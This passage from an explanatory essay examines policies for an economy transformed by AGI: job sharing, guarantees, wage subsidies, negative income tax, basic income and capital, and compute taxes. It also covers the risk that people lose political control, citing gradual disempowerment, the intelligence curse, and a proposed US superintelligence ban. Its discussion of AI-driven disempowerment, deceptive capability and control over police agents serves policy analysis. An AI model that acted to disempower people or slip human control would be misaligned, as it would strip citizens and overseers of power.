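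Ten-hour jobs also suit some kinds of work better than others. Four people can easily share a full-time job serving coffee, but if four auditors share one job, each gets only a quarter of the practice. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, each check would then eventually cost four times as much at the same wage.

Under a job guarantee, the state employs anyone who wants work and can't find it. The closest case with long-term results is the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men environmental work during the Great Depression. Chan and colleagues report that taking part added about a year to the men's lives and 4.6 per cent to their lifetime earnings, though their wages did not rise in the short run. The men also got food and lodging, so the work itself may not explain all of the gain. The higher lifetime earnings also depended on employers wanting to hire them afterwards.

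Gulf states have given many of their citizens well-paid government jobs with light workloads. In 2001 most of these countries employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, possibly because they have better pay and job security. Many young people turned down private jobs while they waited for a government post. After oil prices fell in 2014, the governments found it hard to move citizens into private work.

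A job guarantee gives people an extra choice only if they can refuse the job and still have enough to live on. EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by researchers who helped evaluate an Austrian job guarantee, treats autonomy as central to any comparison between a job guarantee and a basic income.

A wage subsidy makes a worker cheaper to employ. If a machine costs $20 for an hour of work and a person costs $30, a subsidy of just over $10 keeps the person in the job. If the machine's cost falls to $2, the subsidy has to exceed $28. The state is then paying nearly the whole wage, so the subsidy is in effect a job guarantee run by private employers.

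The best-known wage subsidy is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low American wages. Economists long credited it with bringing many single mothers into work in the 1990s, though some now think that welfare reform and a strong economy explain most of the rise in their employment. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has called for tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and for wage insurance, which would compensate people who had to take a lower-paid job. Both could help during a transition. Under AGI, the tax incentives would become steadily more expensive, and wage insurance would help only people who could find another job.

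Governments can preserve jobs by requiring businesses to employ people for certain tasks. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and attendants were still filling drivers' tanks there more than 70 years later. Such a rule needs no public money, but drivers pay for the attendants whether or not they want them, and poor drivers pay as much per tank as rich ones. A staffing rule is easier to defend if the extra person prevents harm. For example, requiring a hospital to employ one nurse for every ten automated drug pumps, instead of one for every 40, would make patients safer as well as provide jobs.

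**Bargaining over automation.** Workers can also trade their consent to automation for part of the savings. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in new machinery in return for job security and about $29 million for a fund that paid for pensions and guaranteed wages. The docks became much more productive, and although the number of jobs eventually fell, the men covered by the deal had received a share of the savings. The union could win these terms because the ports could not run without its members. In the example, the town's workers could demand up to $840,000 a week while employers still needed their 10,000 hours, but they should secure the payments before machines can do that work too.

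All these policies except shorter hours cost about as much as paying everyone the missing $900 directly. A job guarantee, a wage subsidy or a staffing rule also takes up 30 hours of people's time each week. Using that time is worthwhile only if the work is useful or people would choose to do it.

### Negative income tax and universal payments

A negative income tax gives money to people with low incomes and reduces the payment gradually as they earn more. The payment is

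G − t × y,

where G is the payment to someone with no income, y is what the person earns, and t is the share of each extra dollar of earnings that is deducted. If the result is below zero, the person receives nothing.

Suppose the town sets G at $600 a week and t at 50 per cent. If everyone works ten hours and earns $300, each person receives a payment of $450 and has $750 in total. If 250 people work full time instead, they each earn $1,200 and receive no payment, while the other 750 each receive $600. The policy costs $450,000 a week either way, but incomes are much more equal when people share the work. If the last 10,000 hours of work disappear, the payment rises to $600 for everyone without any change in the rules.

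A universal basic income gives everybody the same amount whatever they earn. If the town paid everyone $600 and taxed earnings at 50 per cent, a person who earned $300 would pay $150 in tax and again have $750. The two policies can therefore leave people with identical incomes, and they differ mainly in how they work in practice. A negative income tax needs up-to-date information about earnings, so somebody who loses a job may have to wait for a higher payment. A basic income arrives whether or not a person has a job, but the government must collect and pay out more money.

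Korinek and Juelfs expect that targeting payments to people in need will become less useful as work disappears, because fewer people will have good wages and most will need support.

The main worry about such payments has been that people will stop working. In a US trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. According to the Cato Institute's *Universal Basic Income*, 72 per cent of the first group had jobs, compared with 74 per cent of the second, and the first group worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. Household income from other sources fell by at least $210 for every $1,000 paid.

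In an economy short of workers, it is a real loss when people work less. But in the example, where 1,000 people compete for 10,000 hours of work, anyone who works less leaves more hours for the others. Korinek and Juelfs add that when people can afford to turn down bad jobs, employers have to offer better pay or conditions. The trial can't show how people would behave with a permanent income, or in a town where hardly anyone worked.

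### Taxes and ownership of compute

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* how AI could weaken both sources. They suggest that governments could rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI displaces workers. Later, if AGI systems did most of the production and also used more of the output, human consumption would shrink as a share of the economy, and taxing it would raise too little.

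AI companies have proposed taxing capital instead, including their own profits. Amodei suggested paying for a basic income with a tax on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. OpenAI called for higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and for a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

Whether a tax on AI production reduces inequality depends on what the government taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy where the supply of compute and robots limits growth, so almost all income eventually goes to their owners. In this model, taxing compute and robots and sharing the revenue equally reduces income inequality. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, has no effect on inequality in the long run, presumably because software by then earns almost nothing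 to tax.

Taxing capital could also hurt workers during the transition. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7 per cent higher than without AI, but 9.2 per cent lower if investors are much slower to supply new capital. A tax that discouraged people from building data centres could have a similar effect. Korinek and Juelfs favour taxing land, among other things, because its owners can't respond by producing less of it.

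Another approach is universal basic capital, which gives everyone shares or other assets so that they can live partly on the returns. *Redistributive Policies* finds that this reduces inequality of both wealth and income. A basic income paid for by a capital tax reduces only income inequality, because the same people still own the capital.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a similar result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one person has everything. Without redistribution, the coefficient for wealth was about 0.63. An income tax that funded a basic income barely changed it, but taxes on wealth cut it to about 0.15, even though rich people in the simulation could avoid some of the tax or move capital abroad. When the simulated government paid a basic income without raising enough tax, its debts eventually grew faster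 than the economy.

To replace the missing $900 a week, universal basic capital would have to give each person in the town enough capital to earn $46,800 a year. At a return of 6.5 per cent, the return without AI in the Anthropic Institute's model, each person would need $720,000, or $720 million for the town. At 8.3 per cent, the return in the extreme scenario, each would need about $564,000. Alaska's public fund, which has invested part of the state's oil revenue since the 1970s, usually pays each resident only one or two thousand dollars a year.

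People with little capital need more of it before their wages disappear. Trammell and Ho warn that those with few savings during the transition to AGI may be unable to support themselves afterwards. A government could start by taking a small stake in every large data centre and adding to it each year.

Individuals and public funds would bear different risks. A person who owned shares could sell them to pay a debt, or lose everything if the shares were all in one company and it failed. A public fund could spread that risk by owning part of every AI company, but whoever controlled the government would control the fund, and citizens might lack the political power to protect their payments.

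### Google DeepMind's assessment of 24 policies

Because the future is so uncertain, a government might prefer a policy that does reasonably well in every scenario. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax, with support for selected industries. A shorter essay with the same title, by Jacobs and Imas (2026), evaluates eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare, agency and democratic power, and by whether they are feasible and would last across different futures.

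In decision theory, regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for the future that actually arrives. Suppose evaluators gave three policies these scores out of ten:

| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | No paid work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Universal basic income | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

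Retraining is the best of the three policies if disruption is mild, but useless if there are no jobs to train for. The negative income tax is best in only one future, but it is never more than two points behind the best policy. This fits its design in the town, where payments rise automatically as earnings fall.

The choice depends on the scores. If the evaluators gave the negative income tax 3 instead of 7 in a world without paid work, its largest regret would be 6 and basic income would be chosen instead. DeepMind's assessment used AI agents as evaluators, which makes it practical to compare 24 policies across many futures, and the agents can challenge one another's reasoning. But nobody has observed an economy without paid work, so the agents could only draw on theories and evidence from very different conditions.

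Like AI checkers, agents built on similar models may share biases. If economists have written more favourably about negative income taxes than about job guarantees, every agent may have learned that preference. People rating the policies could be biased too, but a panel of economists, union officials and welfare claimants would probably disagree in more ways than the agents would.

Some of the scores also involve value judgements that evidence can't settle, such as how much income people should give up for more control over their lives. To test the factual part of the scores, researchers could ask the agents to predict the results of income and employment trials before publication. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the agents' judgement about policies for the next few years, when most people will still depend on wages.

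## Could people keep political control once their labour is not needed?

People who live on a negative income tax or payments from a public fund rely on the government to keep paying. Today a government that stopped paying pensions would face strikes and lose tax revenue, and it couldn't be sure that the police would clear protesters from the streets. If machines did the work and the policing, and their owners paid the taxes, people could still vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring the result.

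### Why governments need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence economies and states in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because neither an economy nor a state can run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

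A government needs people for several things:

- **Taxes:** a government that lives on workers' taxes gains when they are healthy, educated and productive.
- **Force:** soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and they are reluctant to hurt the communities they come from.
- **Administration:** officials and judges decide how to apply the rules, so they can soften a cruel one.

AI could weaken all of these. Suppose a school programme costs $5 billion and raises future earnings enough to bring in $6 billion of extra tax. Even a finance minister who doesn't care about children will fund it. If machines do all the work, the programme brings in no extra tax, and the government would make more money by spending the $5 billion on power lines for data centres. Voters may still want the schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund them.

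This change can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and governments automate because they fear falling behind other countries. The companies that gain can then spend their money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect themselves through politics.

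A basic income could replace lost wages and still make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have had to answer to taxpayers partly because they needed the tax revenue. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

They describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state treats them. In the extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them.

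### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) think that governments and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. In their view, AGI removes most of the first reason because, as with oil, a few companies and states would control it and could earn money from it without a productive population.

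People's preference for human workers would not solve this problem. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, but a state that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them themselves.

Governments might not be free to resist. Drago and Laine use an example from MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states have to adopt whatever form of society competes best with the technology of the time. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of warriors in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI could reverse that change if machines fought better than citizens. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are also strong, but they expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run.

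The two works disagree about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly fear that the people who control AI will hold power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose control too, because a president who relies on AI for advice, legislation and intelligence may understand very little of what the state is doing.

Researchers also disagree about what can be done. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful and stops anyone from monopolising AGI. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, required human oversight and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

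Keeping people useful would be a weak defence under AGI. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, workers' share of output fell to 0.01 per cent, so a strike by all of them would hardly matter. To have bargaining power, people need to do something that machines can't quickly take over.

Both arguments assume that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, financial crises or public anger could interrupt it. A long interruption would give people time to react while employers and governments still needed them.

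### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxes on its citizens. Many of these countries are poorer or less democratic than their resource wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

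Norway has had the opposite experience. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains a democracy with one of the highest living standards in the world. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, while Congo gets about a third from mining. The share of revenue that comes from a resource therefore can't explain the difference between the two countries.

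History explains more of the difference between Norway and Congo. The economist Steinar Holden notes that when Norway found oil it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Congo has suffered from conflict and authoritarian rule. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

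Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Eibl and Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. They argue that the difference arose because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services. Omanis got hospitals this way, but not the power to replace the sultan. Generous payments after AGI would likewise be poor evidence that citizens were in control.

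Researchers disagree about whether natural resources cause authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. By that reasoning, a government that owned all the data centres might be more dangerous than one that taxed dozens of competing companies, although the companies could become a political threat themselves.

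Some research on the resource curse is about whether oil drives out other industries. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support the idea that it must. That is reassuring about manufacturing, but it is little evidence of whether governments remain accountable.

The comparison with oil states probably understates the danger of AGI in two ways. Oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, whom AI could replace. They also have a reason to develop other industries because their oil may run out, whereas AI does not run out. Norway has never tested whether people can keep political control when the state does not need their labour, because about 70 per cent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil.

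In another respect, the comparison with oil-rich countries is too gloomy. Many of them found oil before they had strong institutions, but the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, has had elections and courts for more than two centuries. This is less reassuring for China, whose companies build the best open-weight models, because it has no competitive national elections.

### Votes, property and pensioners

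People don't need a job to vote. Students, full-time parents and unemployed people already vote on the same terms as everyone else. Property rights, including share ownership, don't depend on employment either.

Pensioners show that people can have a lot of political power after they stop working. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) models retired people as more "single-minded" in politics, and its data on political participation in different countries support this. Theresa May lost her majority in the UK's 2017 election partly over the prospect of people paying for social care from the value of their homes. However, an article in *The Political Quarterly* finds it less clear that British retirees share a preference for one kind of economic policy.

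Pensioners keep political power without working, but they live among workers who have parents on pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. A government that cut pensions would anger people whose labour it needs. If everyone lived on payments, pensioners' allies would have no economic power either. The example therefore doesn't show that a whole population could keep political power without working.

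Pensioners may also use their power too narrowly. Another article in The Political Quarterly argues that ageing electorates concentrate on protecting the real value of their pensions, and that governments under-invest in education and skills as a result. Voters who lived on a basic income might likewise defend their monthly payment fiercely and take little interest in who controlled the AI systems that funded it.

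AI could help citizens monitor their government. If a city signs 20,000 contracts a year and each takes an hour to read, reading them all would take about twelve volunteers working full time for the year. AI agents could do it overnight and list the contracts that went to councillors' relatives. They could also help thousands of tenants agree on a common set of demands. These uses depend on the city publishing its contracts and on citizens having access to AI that the government doesn't control. The government could use the same technology to identify organisers and stop a protest before it began.

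### If AI runs administration and policing

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders and soldiers held back from carrying out their orders. The 190 legislators who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. The legislators had the legal authority to end martial law, but they also depended on soldiers being unwilling to remove them by force.

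Machines that obeyed every order from the president would have removed that protection. Votes and property rights would then be only as secure as the systems that enforced them. A president who lost an election could stay in office if the police ignored the result, and could take people's shares if an automated registry accepted his instructions. Even if journalists and their AI tools exposed both crimes, people might be unable to stop him.

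Automated police could also be safer than human police if they reliably refused unlawful orders. LawAI's idea that AI agents should have legal duties could apply to them. A police agent required to obey the constitution might protect parliament better than a frightened conscript would. But someone would have to define an unlawful order in advance, and anyone able to retrain the agents could change the definition.

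To prevent this, a country could require parliament and the courts to approve any change to police agents. It could also give the courts and the election authority AI systems from different suppliers, and keep some armed officers human. These safeguards would cost money and slow decisions, so governments would be tempted to drop them in an emergency, when they would matter most.

Automation could weaken people's political control even without a coup. If AI systems draft the laws, interpret them and decide claims, elected politicians may approve rules that neither they nor the voters understand. Voters could still remove a government they disliked, but its successor might rely on the same systems and advice.

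Voting is the strongest of the replies, as long as the incumbent can't control the count or the police. Property rights and public scrutiny depend on the same limits on the incumbent, and the comparison with pensioners doesn't cover a state that runs without human officials. People therefore need to secure these limits while governments still depend on their labour, much as the dockworkers secured protections in 1960 while their employers still needed them.

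### Who could set the limits

Societies could divide decisions about automation between several bodies:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they could enforce | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected bodies | Legislators or local councils | Human-only posts, taxes, permits for data centres | Companies move elsewhere or pay for election campaigns |
| Independent regulator | Appointed experts | Tests, licences, fines and shutdowns | It relies on companies for information, or a president replaces its leaders |
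| Dispersed ownership | Citizens or a fund's trustees | Votes on company directors and policies | People sell their shares, or founders keep most of the votes |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents picked by lottery | Usually only recommendations | The government ignores them |
| Ban | Legislators, with inspectors and courts | Prison, closure of companies, destruction of systems | Work continues abroad or in secret |

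Elected bodies have the clearest right to decide, and they can use their control over things that are hard to hide, such as land and electricity. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a bill from March that would let people approve or reject the building of AI data centres in their communities. A town could use this power to demand lower electricity bills or better jobs. But the power covers only where data centres are built, not what they are used for, and a company rejected by one town might find a poorer one that would accept it.

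A regulator can employ people who understand the technology and can examine a system before anyone uses it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Senator Hawley's bill in the U.S. Senate, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Since the president appoints and can dismiss the secretary, the programme would not be independent of the White House. A commission whose members served long, overlapping terms would be harder for one president to control, but also harder for voters to correct.

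Citizens can own shares in AI companies without gaining control of them. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, so a million citizens who each owned a few ordinary shares could not overrule him. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Such a fund could vote as one large shareholder, but the government in power might control its votes.

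Citizens' assemblies are harder to corrupt in advance because nobody knows who will be chosen. The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes separate juries for AI safety, the economic transition, and rights, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. Members could use open-source AI to question expert evidence, though whoever built the AI might then influence the verdict.

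Citizens' assemblies have succeeded when politicians had to respond to them. In Ireland, an assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on automation would need a route to a binding vote, as Ireland's had.

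More democracy wouldn't fully solve gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy could make the state easier to manipulate if AI shaped what voters believed. They also expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that limit AI may lose power to countries that don't.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

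The most ambitious attempt at prevention so far is the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and published on 23 September. The Act defines a superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AGI that only matched people at mental work would therefore be illegal, even if it had no robots and did nothing harmful.

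The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to close (the "corporate death penalty").

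The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that existing models already have some of these abilities. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", so the bill might outlaw products that companies now sell. The bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

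Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepts part of the plan. He wants an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban that would bind only the United States. The think tank ITIF (2026) rejects the whole approach because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs.

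Some people who build these systems support the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Casar denies that the bill would stop all AI and expects AI to produce medical breakthroughs.

Enforcement would depend heavily on other countries. Under the bill, the US government would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Until other countries agreed, a company abroad could continue the work that an American company had to abandon. President Trump describes AI as a race with China and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He would appoint the head of the new department, so the ban might have little effect under a president who opposed it.

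The ban would also fail to cover gradual disempowerment caused by many narrower systems. One system might collect taxes, another assess benefit claims and a third direct police patrols, without any of them matching people across a broad range of tasks. Together they could still end most of a government's dependence on human officials. Rules requiring people to hold certain public offices would address that danger more directly.

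The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The full bill uses the term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would have to specify how much of AI research people must still do themselves. That limit is already hard to set. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.
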